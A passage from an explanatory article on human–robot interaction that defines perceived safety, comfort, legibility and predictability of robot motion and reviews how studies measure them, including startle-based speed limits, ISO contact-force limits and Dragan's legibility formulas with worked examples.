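# Which properties of robot motion people care about, and which they can judge

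## What do perceived safety, legibility, predictability and comfort mean?

Human–robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work together, communicate and share space, and part of it concerns how robots move. When a robot carries parcels through an office, cleans a station floor or passes tools to a factory worker, the people nearby react to how it moves as well as to what it gets done. Descriptions of these reactions often use the terms perceived safety, legibility, predictability and comfort. The terms overlap in everyday speech, and researchers do not always distinguish them either.

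Suppose a delivery robot, about waist-high, is carrying a parcel along an office corridor as a woman walks towards it. There is room for both if one of them gives way, and the robot can pass her on the window side or on the side with the office doors. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024) calls such a meeting an "encounter", meaning that the person and the robot share a space and are aware of one another but don't actively interact. If mobile robots move into homes and other buildings, most of the time people spend with them will probably consist of encounters.

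### Four properties in one corridor

Perceived safety is how safe the woman feels near the robot, regardless of the actual risk. Comfort is how free she is of unease, strain or annoyance when the robot moves nearby. Legibility is how early and confidently an observer who does not know the robot's goal can infer it from the motion. Predictability is how closely the motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. A goal is usually a place or an object, but *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes how researchers have extended the term to include the side on which a robot plans to pass an oncoming walker, which is the goal that matters in the corridor.

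Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, trace legibility and predictability to inferences in opposite directions. Legible motion helps an observer infer the goal from the action, as when someone sees a person pour beans into a grinder and infers that the goal is coffee. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, such as the beans going into the grinder when the goal is coffee. They compare this to handwriting, which people keep legible for others but let lapse into a habitual scrawl in a diary, where a friend who opened it would expect the scrawl.

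Suppose the robot drives straight down the middle of the corridor and moves over to the window side two metres before it reaches the woman. A colleague at reception, who knows that it always passes by the windows, expects this efficient path, so the motion is predictable. The woman cannot tell which side it will take until the last moment, so the motion is not legible. If the robot moves over to the windows from ten metres away, she knows at once which side it will take, but the colleague wonders why it is taking a longer path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same contrast for a robot reaching for one of two adjacent targets, where a straight line is predictable but ambiguous, and an early curve is less efficient but reveals the target. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) confirmed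 in experiments that the two properties can contradict each other.

Physical safety is how likely a robot is to injure someone and how severe the injury would be, regardless of how safe people feel. In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) had 21 people watch Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, walk towards them and drop a screwdriver about a metre away. The participants knew that software stopped the robot short of them and that someone held an emergency stop ready. They still rated it more dangerous at 2 metres per second than at half a metre per second, 2.37 against 2.09 on a six-point scale. The difference was small, as the researchers had expected with these precautions, but there was hardly any real danger at either speed to account for it. People can also underestimate danger. Soft robots often seem gentle and safe, as Pagliarani, Stölzle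 and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, but softness alone does not limit the force of a contact.

Comfort is broader than perceived safety. People who are afraid aren't comfortable, but a robot can also make someone uncomfortable without frightening them, for example by creeping along the middle of a corridor and making them wait. The definition behind the field's most widely used safety questionnaire includes both danger and comfort. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, define perceived safety as the level of danger a user perceives and the user's level of comfort. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), participants answered separate questions about emotional state, perceived safety and social comfort after each trial, but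 the items for emotional state included "comfort" and "predictability".

A robot's motion can be legible and predictable without feeling safe or comfortable. A robot that moves to the window side of a corridor early and unmistakably, but passes people at a sprint with a hand's breadth to spare, is legible but also frightening and unpleasant. An employee who has met it every morning for a year can predict each movement and still flinch, and still resent having to press against the wall. Conversely, a slow robot that wanders about at the far end of the corridor may be neither legible nor predictable and bother no one. The properties do influence one another, and *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety and comfort. Such influences have to be established by experiment because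 they don't follow from the definitions.

### What instruments measure and what people judge

A trajectory is the path a robot takes together with its timing. A feature is a measurable quantity of a trajectory, such as its duration, its top speed or the peak force of a contact. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is another feature, and low jerk is one measure of smoothness. Clearance is the smallest distance between robot and person during a motion, so one motion has a clearance for every person near it. In *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot passed a group of pedestrians with a clearance of 0.95 metres for the nearest walker and about 2.53 metres for the farthest. Anyone with the recording can check these distances, but a person has to judge whether 0.95 metres is enough.

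Legibility and predictability seem to be an intermediate case, because a computer can score a trajectory for both, but only with a model of what the observer expects, for instance that robots take the shortest path. Dragan and Srinivasa say that one of the key challenges is finding out what each observer really expects the robot to minimise. Until someone has checked the model against people, a calculated legibility score is only a prediction of how legible they will find the motion.

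### How researchers collect judgements

Most raters, the people who score motions or choose between them, fill in a questionnaire. For perceived safety, they most often use part of the Godspeed series, which Bartneck and colleagues compiled for robot developers. The safety part has three word pairs: anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm and quiescent/surprised. The rater marks a point from 1 to 5 between the words of each pair. The instruction above the pairs, as Molan and colleagues reproduce it, is "Please rate your emotional state on these scales".

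The rater reports her own emotional state, and none of the items concerns the robot, its motion or the chance of injury. Bartneck and colleagues openly assumed that a robot that seems dangerous makes people tense. This assumption can fail in both directions in the corridor. A woman who is late for a meeting is agitated before the robot comes into view, and one who has not noticed the robot is calm. The problem is worse with video, because a rater who answers honestly is describing how she feels while sitting at a screen.

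Ratings on the Godspeed perceived-safety items do change with large differences in motion. When Bartneck and colleagues had 16 people watch an industrial robot arm at three speeds, higher speeds went with lower ratings of relaxation (a correlation of −0.53) and higher ratings of surprise (0.70). *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues, 2020) tested a subtler difference. In that study, 38 people cleared away cups with a robot that either changed speed at a constant rate or eased into and out of each movement, as animated characters do. Perceived safety averaged almost the same for both, at 3.93 and 3.98. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a scale's items vary together, was 0.63, below the customary threshold of 0.7. Participants may have felt no difference, or the three items may have been too loosely related to detect one. The HRI Scale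 Database, an online catalogue that grades questionnaires by how carefully they were developed, gives the Godspeed series 23 per cent in its entry *Godspeed scale* (2024).

The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) scores 85 in the HRI Scale Database. It has 18 items for warmth, competence and discomfort, and the discomfort items are words such as "scary", "awkward" and "dangerous". Discomfort here is a trait the rater sees in the robot, which differs from how comfortable a person feels near one in a corridor. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024), the developers never explicitly defined discomfort. They also validated the scale on images of robots, which Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng object to in *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction* before presenting their own Human–Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES). HRIES measures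 sociability, agency, animacy and disturbance, and they tested it on pictures, videos and finally a real robot. Agrawal and colleagues used the disturbance part, with the words "scary", "creepy", "uncanny" and "weird", to rate a robot's way of passing. A rater could apply all of these words to a photograph, so the score mixes the robot's looks with its motion. To measure the effect of motion alone, a researcher has to keep the robot the same and vary the trajectory.

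Molan and colleagues instead measured perceived danger, using a 12-item scale. Its items cover both feelings ("How nervous would you feel?") and estimates of harm ("How severely might you be injured?"). The scale predicted how people ranked three robot videos, by danger and also by safety, better than the Godspeed items did. Online raters had to answer as if they were the person in the video. This wording addresses the problem that they were not near the robot, but it means they imagined their feelings instead of reporting them.

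People answer questionnaires after the event and may give the answers they think are acceptable. Bartneck and colleagues advise developers to use the scores only to compare one version of a robot with another; an average of 3.9, for example, does not mean that a robot is safe enough. A single score also doesn't show when a person felt uneasy. A handheld slider can record that, but in an early trial that Bartneck and colleagues describe, only 7 of 28 participants produced data that the researchers considered reliable.

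Researchers can measure behaviour without asking people questions. A motion tracker can record whether someone meeting a robot in a corridor steps aside, slows down or turns a shoulder. In *Safe Spot* (2024), researchers logged the positions of person and robot ten times a second. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that counted the involuntary jumps and twitches of people startled by a robot. Stepping aside is harder to interpret than these reactions, which are hard to fake, because it may express fear, courtesy or a correct guess about where the robot is going. People's behaviour can also differ from their opinions. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a study in which people carried out irreversible requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it as less trustworthy.

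Bodily signals such as heart rate and skin conductance (which rises as a person sweats) can be measured continuously without interrupting anyone. They indicate arousal, but Bartneck and colleagues warn that arousal from anger looks the same as arousal from joy. The studies they review had mixed results. One found a strong correlation between people's physiological responses and their reported feelings near a robot arm. Another found no relation between heart rate and the motions of a virtual robot, although people rated their fear higher when the robot moved faster. When Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues slowed a robot arm in response to heart rate, productivity fell and perceived safety did not improve (*Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction*, 2022).

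In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses the better of two motions. The rater does not have to decide what a "4" means on a rating scale, and the method works well for small differences. But as Agrawal and colleagues object, preferring one trajectory does not show that either is acceptable, since a rater may prefer a near miss to a collision. The choice alone also does not show why the rater made it.

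Comparisons are useful outside the laboratory because robots can learn from them. A reward function assigns a score to each motion, and in training the robot learns to move in ways that maximise that score. An engineer can write a reward function for duration or clearance, but Pagliarani and colleagues point out that people's expectations are rarely available as an explicit formula. The robot therefore has to learn the reward function from what people choose, demonstrate or correct.

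### Four tests of whether people can judge a property

"People can judge this from a video" may mean several things, and a rater can pass one test while failing another.

Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again. A rater who picks between two motions at random will repeat her answer half the time, so a rate near 50 per cent means that her choices carry no information. A high rate doesn't show that she is judging the right property, because a rater who always picks the slower clip is perfectly consistent even if the question was about legibility. Cronbach's alpha can't replace a repeat test, since it compares several items on one occasion, and Bartneck and colleagues had no study large enough for a meaningful repeat test of their questionnaires. Repeat tests are harder to interpret with a real robot in the room, because people get used to robots.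 Tusseyeva and colleagues found that perceived safety rose with habituation during the experiment, so a rater who changes her answer on the tenth pass may be accurately reporting a changed feeling.

Agreement between raters is how closely different people's answers about the same motion match. If raters disagree about which of two passes came closer, someone is wrong, but if they disagree about which was more comfortable, they may just feel differently about the motion. In that case, the average of their answers doesn't represent any particular person. Raters can also agree and all be wrong, for example when they all watch from the same poor angle.

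Judgments of perceived safety and comfort should be tested against what the person who encountered the robot says she felt. If a woman who meets a robot in a corridor is frightened, the encounter did not feel safe to her, even if a hundred onlookers were calm. This test is hard to run because it requires a real encounter and her account of it, which has the weaknesses of any self-report.

People's judgments can be checked against a physical measurement when an instrument can determine the right answer, such as which motion was faster, which came closer or which would have struck harder. Pagliarani and colleagues propose asking people to estimate a robot's limits, such as the contact it can tolerate, and subtracting the measured value from each estimate. They would report overestimates and underestimates separately, because overestimating a robot may lead to unexpected contact, while underestimating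 it only leads people to leave it unused.

Researchers can test legibility by comparing an observer's guess about the robot's goal with its actual goal. If she says "window side" after three seconds, they can check the robot's log to see whether she was right. Predictability has no such record, because it depends on how someone who already knows the goal expects the robot to move, and researchers have to find that out from people before the robot moves.

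## What makes people feel safe or unsafe near a moving robot?

How safe people feel near a robot depends on its motion, but also on other factors, such as whether they can stop it and how often they have encountered it before. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 114 papers published up to 2020 on robot arms, wheeled robots, humanoids, drones and self-driving vehicles. In general, people felt safer when a robot was slow, far away and not too large, and when it moved fluently and predictably. The survey records which papers found each effect but doesn't pool effect sizes, so it shows the direction of the effects better than their strength. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories and lasted minutes or hours.

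### Speed and distance

Studies find fairly consistently that people are more comfortable near slower robots. Butler and Agah, in one of the experiments that Rubagotti and colleagues review, found that people were least comfortable with a humanoid moving at about 1 metre per second and liked robots best at a quarter of that speed. Arai and colleagues combined questionnaires with skin conductance and concluded that an industrial arm should stay at least 2 metres from a person and never exceed 0.5 metres per second to avoid causing mental strain. But when Dehais and colleagues had a robot hand people a bottle, participants judged the medium speed safest. At the low speed, they tried to take the bottle before the arm had finished moving.

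The distances at which people feel safe vary much more from study to study. Keeping to the 2 metres that Arai and colleagues recommend would rule out most encounters that people accept with wheeled robots. Participants who showed a wheeled robot around a room preferred it to be 0.45 to 1.2 metres away, while people busy with a task of their own could feel discomfort when a robot came within 3 metres. A figure for safe-feeling distance is therefore of little use unless the robot and the task are also specified.

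People also accept higher speeds from a robot that is farther away. When Wojciechowska and colleagues flew a drone towards 24 people, the participants' comfort fell when it came very near and stayed low after it had backed off. In such cases, the clearance over the whole motion may predict how a person feels better than the current distance does.

### Sudden movement and loss of control

In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, people who watched a drone found sudden acceleration, flips and unsteady manoeuvres threatening. Syrdal and colleagues programmed a wheeled robot to adapt to people instead of treating them as obstacles, but participants were less comfortable with it because they found its movements harder to predict. Warnings help in some settings. Advance notice of each movement reduced strain in an experiment by Arai and colleagues, but when Chen and colleagues had a robot wipe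 the forearms of 56 people, those who got no spoken warning were more comfortable.

*Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021) compared odd movements with loss of control and malfunction in the same 27 young adults. Each participant sat and played a quiz with Pepper, a wheeled humanoid 1.2 metres tall. After each of five rounds, they rated how safe they felt on eight word pairs, from 1 to 5. The average rating for the first round, when Pepper behaved normally, was 3.70.

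In the round with unpredictable movements, Pepper announced an error and stood still for half a minute. It then rolled towards the participant with an alarm sounding, stopped about 60 centimetres away and opened and closed its hands. The average rating was 3.54, which did not differ significantly from the first round. In another round, meant to weaken the sense of control, Pepper came equally close, showed arithmetic problems and demanded an answer every second and a half. The rating dropped to 2.97. The lowest rating, 2.90, came when Pepper failed to understand speech and marked correct answers as wrong.

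Pepper came within 60 centimetres in both the second and third of these situations, so distance alone can't explain the drop. Participants had to stay seated, and one said she felt trapped because she couldn't move back. Another pressed the button on a sensor wristband seven times, hoping to correct the robot. The experiment is weaker evidence about motion because most of the manipulations were speech. A brief odd movement that delays a quiz by half a minute may also matter less than the same movement from a robot carrying something heavy.

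Perceived safety correlated strongly with the sense of control (0.72) and with comfort (0.78). Part of this correlation comes from the questionnaires themselves, because the eight word pairs for perceived safety include "lack in control"/"in control" and "uncomfortable"/"comfortable". A participant who felt powerless would therefore score low on perceived safety as well as control, even if she saw no danger. This makes the differences between rounds better evidence than the correlations.

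Other experiments support the role of control without this overlap. Pollak and colleagues, whose work Rubagotti and colleagues describe, had people do a joint task with a robot arm. Participants had lower heart rates and felt better able to cope when they started each operation themselves than when the arm did. Passengers on an automated shuttle said they felt safe partly because of the emergency button. In the quiz experiment, several people told Akalin and colleagues they had felt comfortable because they knew the experimenter could come in if something went wrong. A woman alone in a corridor with a delivery robot has no such reassurance, so laboratory ratings of perceived safety may be too high.

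### From startle to a speed limit

Startling a person can be dangerous as well as unpleasant, because they may jerk a hand into the path of a robot that would otherwise have missed it. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) measured how often a robot arm startled people at various speeds and distances, then developed a speed limiter to keep such involuntary movements rare.

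Twenty-nine participants sat in front of a tablet and answered a quiz, which kept them about as occupied as assembly work would. The arm traced squares 44 centimetres from the tablet. At some point it moved towards the participant and stopped at one of six distances, in random order, between 0 and 25 centimetres from the tablet's edge. In one set of trials it approached at 0.25 metres per second, in the other at 0.55 to 1 metre per second. In the faster set, the arm moved at the highest speed it could reach during each approach, so the approaches that ended closest were also the fastest, and the effects of speed and distance can't be separated in those trials. After learning to program the arm, participants went through the approaches again.

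Two people independently coded the videos for signs of startle and surprise, such as rapid blinking, shoulder jerks, a frozen posture, raised eyebrows and a delayed smile of relief. They counted a sign only if it followed a movement of the arm that the participant had noticed. The main coder did not know the purpose of the study when he began. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.805 between the two coders and 0.84 between the main coder's first pass and his second, two months later.

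From these counts Kirschner and colleagues calculated how often each combination of speed and distance caused an involuntary movement. They chose 15 per cent as the acceptable rate and drew a straight line through the combinations that stayed below it. The speeds they later tested fit the formula

v = 0.03 + 1.5 d

where v is the highest permitted speed in metres per second and d the distance in metres. The limit applies within about 30 centimetres. A second module, the Safe Motion Unit, calculates the highest speed that would not injure the person in a collision, and the arm moves at whichever is lowest of the two limits and the speed its task calls for.

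Eleven new participants tested the limiter. The table gives the share of approaches in which each coder saw a startle or surprise reaction.

| Distance | Permitted speed | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

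Kirschner and colleagues count this as a success at five of the six distances. But at 5 centimetres, only one coder's figure is below 15 per cent, and one reaction more or fewer would change the rate by about five percentage points. The limiter clearly failed at the edge of the tablet, roughly 4 centimetres from the participants' fingertips. The arm was already moving at only 3 centimetres per second there, so slowing it further would hardly have helped.

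The speed limit is also based on people who had already seen the robot approach. Participants startled far more on the first approach than on any later one, and the researchers excluded that approach when they calculated the rates. The rates therefore don't cover visitors who have never seen the arm move, the people it is most likely to startle.

Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety*, examined whether the limit should differ from person to person. According to Hamad and colleagues' summary of the results, gender, age, profession and anxiety about technology had no significant influence on involuntary movements, but people got used to the motions quickly. In questionnaires from the Pepper experiment, however, women reported lower perceived safety than men (3.06 against 3.67), and people who scored high on neuroticism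 also felt less safe. Startle and reported safety are probably different reactions, so a limiter that prevents startle may do little to make people feel safer.

### Familiarity and the meetings with Spot

Most studies find that familiarity makes people more willing to let a robot come close. In an experiment by Walters and colleagues, people who had previously worked with a wheeled robot stopped 51 centimetres from it on average, while newcomers stopped at 73 centimetres. Koay and colleagues followed 12 people over five weeks and found that they let the robot come closer at the end than at the beginning.

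*Safe Spot* seems to contradict this. Its 21 participants each walked past or across the path of the four-legged robot Spot 32 times. In the "dominant" version, Spot trotted on extended legs with its arm raised, while in the "submissive" one it crawled on bent legs with its arm retracted. Its top speed was 0.5 metres per second in both. Participants rated the submissive version as safer, at 3.5 out of 5 against 3.2, and head-on meetings as less safe than crossings by the same margin. Height, gait and arm position all changed together, so the study can't show which of them mattered. One participant who preferred the dominant version thought the crouching robot looked like a stalking animal about to pounce.

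Participants' measured behaviour did not match their ratings. They kept about the same distance from both versions and took about the same time to pass each. They reached the intersection before Spot in 81.5 per cent of crossings, with no significant difference between the versions. The tape-marked corridor was only 1.2 metres wide, which may have left them little room to act on a preference.

Before the study, 11 of the participants had encountered Spot in person, and the other 10 knew it only from photos, videos or other media. Those who had encountered it in person gave lower safety ratings than the others (3.3 against 3.5). The researchers had expected the opposite. This comparison can't establish that seeing the real robot makes people more wary than seeing it in videos.

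Nobody assigned the participants to these groups, so people at a technical university who had already met Spot may differ from the others in what they study, how critically they look at robots or what they have seen one do wrong. Everyone also met Spot 32 times before filling in the questionnaire, so both groups had plenty of experience with it by then. The comparison concerns meetings before the study, and the researchers knew little about those.

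The statistical evidence is weak as well. The reported p-value of 0.03 is consistent with an analysis that treats about 80 ratings as independent, although they came from only 21 people, who each rated several situations. Averaging each person's ratings before the analysis would probably give weaker evidence of a difference. To test the effect of meeting the robot, researchers would have to randomly assign people who had never met it to either meet it or watch a video, and then compare the two groups' ratings.

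The comments in *Safe Spot* are more useful than the group averages. One participant was less comfortable near the robot after it seemed to stumble while turning. Another noticed that it sometimes stopped and sometimes kept walking in the same situation, and thought this could frighten people. Promotional videos rarely show robots stumbling, so experiences like these could explain how more contact makes someone feel less safe.

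### A personal exponent for perceived safety

If people differ this much, a robot could in principle learn how each person responds to distance and speed. *Integrating Perceptions* presents a model of this kind, which gives a safety score between 0 and 1:

S = [(d − v²/2A − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)]^ρ

Here d is the distance in metres, v the speed at which robot and person approach each other, and A the robot's maximum deceleration. The term v²/2A is the stopping distance. The constants 0.46 and 3.7 are the outer limits, in metres, of the intimate and social zones in personal space research. Scores below 0 become 0, and scores above 1 become 1. The exponent ρ (rho) differs for each person, and a low value means the person tolerates closeness.

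Suppose a robot that can brake at 1 metre per second squared is 2 metres away and approaching at 0.75 metres per second. It needs 0.28 metres to stop, so the expression in brackets is 0.39. For this same motion, the score is 0.39 for a person with a ρ of 1, 0.76 for a person with a ρ of 0.29, and 0.15 for a person with a ρ of 2.

The researchers tested the model with 61 people in a simulated medical evacuation. Thirty-one played casualties whom a wheeled robot picked up and carried, and 30 stood by as it passed. The robot drove at 0.3 or 0.75 metres per second on its own, or at 0.5 under remote control, which the participants didn't know about. After the experiment, the researchers found the value of ρ that brought the model's scores closest to each person's safety ratings. The average ρ was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders.

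The resulting scores correlated moderately with answers to a separate question about overall safety, at 0.51 for casualties and 0.45 for bystanders. But those answers came from the same trials as the ratings used for fitting, and the researchers didn't test whether a person's ρ predicts their ratings on another day. They also didn't use the fitted values to steer the robot, so the study doesn't show whether people would feel safer with a robot that adapts to them.

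It is also unclear what ρ measures. The study interprets the casualties' lower values as a sign that they felt safer, but the casualties rated the relevant part of the trial lower than bystanders did (3.85 against 4.29 out of 5). A likely explanation is that the robot had to come right up to the casualties. At such a short distance, the model can produce even a moderately good rating only if the exponent is low.

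The same problem affects the result on repetition. The casualties' average score fell from 0.88 in the first trial of each kind to 0.83 in the second, which the study reports as a loss of perceived safety, but their direct ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11. The ratings are better evidence of how safe they felt, and they suggest that repetition made people feel safer.

### Feeling safe and being safe

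The model in *Integrating Perceptions* includes distance and braking but not mass or force, so a cardboard robot and a steel one get the same score if they move the same way. Industrial safety standards treat contact separately. Part 2 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, includes the requirements for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO had published these in 2016 as a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066.

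Under these rules a robot can avoid harm by stopping before it reaches a person, or by keeping any contact below limits for force and pressure. The limits come from research on pain and differ between parts of the body. ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to press on the chest or hand with up to 140 newtons, but on the face with only 65. The limit for the chest and hand doubles if the contact is a brief blow and the person can recoil. Pressure has its own limits because the same force does more damage through a sharp edge than through a broad pad.

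To estimate the force of a blow, ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring. The energy of the impact, ½μv², goes into compressing a spring of stiffness k, which stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

F = v√(μk)

where μ combines the moving mass of the robot with that of the body part. Using the specification's values for the chest, a robot with a moving mass of 5 kilograms that hits a person at half a metre per second exerts about 167 newtons. With 20 kilograms it exerts about 289, which is over the limit of 280. Someone watching the two robots approach might see no difference at all.

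How safe people feel matches how safe they are when both depend on the same features. People feel safer when a robot is slow and far away, and such a robot does hit less hard and has more room to stop. They are also wary of large robots, which tend to be heavy. When Kulić and Croft planned a robot arm's movements to minimise the force of a possible collision, participants were less anxious, particularly when it moved fast. When Abtahi and colleagues put a cage around a drone's rotors, all participants came within 45 centimetres of it, compared with 42 per cent without the cage.

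People can also feel more fear than the danger warrants, as they did in the study by Molan and colleagues when Spot approached them with an emergency stop in place. A robot can meet the contact limits and still cause such fear. Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, call physical safety necessary but not sufficient for safe interaction, and *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) treats physical safety and social acceptability as separate goals of motion design.

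It is more dangerous to overestimate a robot's safety than to underestimate it. In a study by Fitter and colleagues, people who played a hand-clapping game with a humanoid robot felt safer when its arms were stiffer. Other things being equal, a stiffer arm yields less and can push harder in an unplanned contact. The participants may have taken firmness as a sign of precision, which would be a reasonable way to judge how well the robot plays but not how hard it hits. In a driving experiment by Rahmati and colleagues, nine drivers followed an automated car more closely than a human-driven one. This was a mistake only if the automated car was at least as likely to brake suddenly, which the experiment didn't establish.

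Experiments are much better at detecting unnecessary fear than misplaced confidence. Researchers may not expose volunteers to a serious risk of injury, so nearly every robot in these studies was safe, and participants who felt safe were usually right. Some ethics boards also require researchers to tell participants that they are safe. Duncan and colleagues suspect this is why the height of an approaching drone made no difference in their study. To measure overconfidence, researchers need dummies or instruments that record what a collision would do. Hamad and colleagues cite crash tests with dummies in which service robots and personal mobility devices could cause several serious injuries above a certain speed, and the person could also suffer a head injury from falling to the ground. Force is hard to judge even beside the robot, and later sections discuss whether video shows it at all.

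### What habituation changes

Repeated exposure makes people less startled by a robot without changing the robot. The arm that startled people on its first approach had the same mass on its sixth, so it would have hit them just as hard at the same speed. Some of the change is welcome, because people who no longer flinch are less likely to jerk into the robot's path. They may also have learned something true about the robot, such as that it stops in front of them.

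But people also come closer to a robot as they get used to it. In the study by Walters and colleagues, experienced participants stood 22 centimetres nearer to the robot than newcomers did. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers that distance in 0.44 seconds, so if it fails to stop, an experienced person has that much less time to get out of the way.

People can lose their fear even when a hazard is obvious. In another study that Rubagotti and colleagues describe, Eden and colleagues gave 17 people a ride on an automated shuttle that travelled at 20 kilometres per hour. Those who had worried about safety beforehand were reassured afterwards, although the shuttle had no seat belts and its hard stops had thrown passengers forward.

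Rare failures are the hardest to learn about from experience. Someone who has passed a delivery robot a hundred times without a collision has good reason to expect the next pass to go well, but that record is still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a collision rate as high as almost 3 in 100.

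## When can people tell what a robot is about to do?

Legibility is how much a person can tell about what a robot will do from a few seconds of its motion, and predictability is how well the motion matches what the person already expects. A visitor seeing a delivery robot for the first time has only those few seconds to go by, while someone who meets it every morning has learned which side it passes on. In 2013, Dragan and colleagues turned both properties into formulas so that a robot could plan its motion with an observer in mind. Many later methods use these formulas as the baseline they try to improve on.

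### From a partial path to a guess

The formulas rest on a principle from psychology: people, even infants, expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently. To apply it, a robot needs a cost C, a number that rises as a path becomes less efficient. Path length is the simplest choice. The predictability score is then

predictability = exp(−C)

The cheapest path to the goal gets the highest score, and each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

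An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason the other way round. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that she compares the possible goals by asking how well each would explain the motion so far. For each goal G, the calculation adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the cheapest way on from the current position, then subtracts the cost of the cheapest path from the start. The result, D(G), is the detour the robot would be making if G were its goal. The observer's probability for G is

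P(G) = p(G) exp(−D(G)) / sum of p(G′) exp(−D(G′)) over all goals G′

where p(G) is how likely she thought the goal was before the robot moved.

Legibility is the average probability she gives to the true goal G* over the whole motion, weighted by time:

legibility = ∫ P(G*, t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is usually the time remaining, so the earliest moments count most. Near the end of the motion, people can infer the goal from almost any path, but by then knowing it is of little use.

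Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and two cups stand 5 units away, at (−3, 4) and (3, 4). The observer thinks both cups are equally likely goals, and the cost is path length. The hand moves one unit straight towards the right-hand cup and is now 4 units from that cup and 4.82 from the other. If the goal is the right-hand cup, the robot has made no detour, so that cup gets a weight of exp(0) = 1. If the goal is the left-hand cup, the detour is 1 + 4.82 − 5 = 0.82, so that cup gets a weight of exp(−0.82) = 0.44. The observer therefore gives the right-hand cup a probability of 1/1.44, or 0.69.

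If the hand first moves one unit due right, it leaves the shortest path to either cup, but the detour is only 0.47 units for the right-hand cup, compared with 1.66 for the left-hand one. The weights are 0.62 and 0.19, which makes the probability of the right-hand cup 0.77, so the observer is surer of the goal after the same distance. If the hand then goes straight to the right-hand cup, the whole path is 5.47 units long instead of 5, and its predictability score falls to 0.62 times its value for the straight path.

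The advantage comes almost entirely at the beginning of the motion. After two units of travel, the probabilities are 0.86 for the straight path and 0.88 for the other. Over the whole motion, at constant speed, the legibility scores are 0.77 and 0.81. In this example, the robot gives up a good deal of predictability for a small gain in legibility.

### Scoring the guess

Legibility is the easiest of the four properties to score objectively, because an observer's guess about the goal is either right or wrong. A researcher only has to stop the motion early and ask the observer where the robot is going.

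In the first user studies, novices watched recordings of reaching motions by a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. They saw only the first part of a motion, then named the goal and rated their confidence. Dragan and colleagues found support for their formulas in these guesses.

Later researchers proposed rival formulas, and each group usually tested its own against one alternative. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, collected people's guesses first and checked ten formulas against them. They filmed a robot arm reaching for one of three objects along eight hand-designed paths. About 80 online participants watched each path (640 participants in all) and guessed which object the arm was reaching for after 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the motion.

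People generally guessed correctly more often as they saw more of a path, but one path was harder to read halfway through than a quarter of the way through. Most people at first guessed wrong about another path, which the researchers had designed to mislead. The correlations between the formulas' scores and the share of correct guesses were around 0.5 in absolute value. Only one formula did much better, and its score includes people's own guesses, so a robot can't use it without asking people for them.

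Even 0.5 may overstate how well the formulas match people's guesses, because the correlation pools excerpts of different lengths and people guess better from longer ones. Any score that rises as the hand nears the object will therefore correlate with people's accuracy to some extent, even if it can't distinguish a clear path from a confusing one. Pooling can also lower the correlation. Several formulas had negative correlations because they penalise length, which grows with each longer excerpt. In a second test, with 102 people and a simulated arm, the camera angle changed how often people guessed correctly, yet most of the formulas give a path the same score from every angle.

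The emphasis on early moments has better support. In *Legibot*, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024) simulated the humanoid robot Pepper delivering an item in a restaurant and filmed it from the customers' seats. They asked 132 people whether the robot was coming to them or to someone else. In the first and second quarters of the path, people guessed correctly significantly more often when the robot took a legible path than an ordinary one. In the third quarter, the difference was not significant.

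Percentages of correct guesses are hard to compare across studies because they depend on how many answers people can choose from. With two possible goals, someone guessing at random will still be right about half the time.

### Working beside the robot

Watching a clip and naming the robot's goal is an artificial task. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested whether legible motion helps people who have to act on what they infer. Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch ingredients from bins of the same colour.

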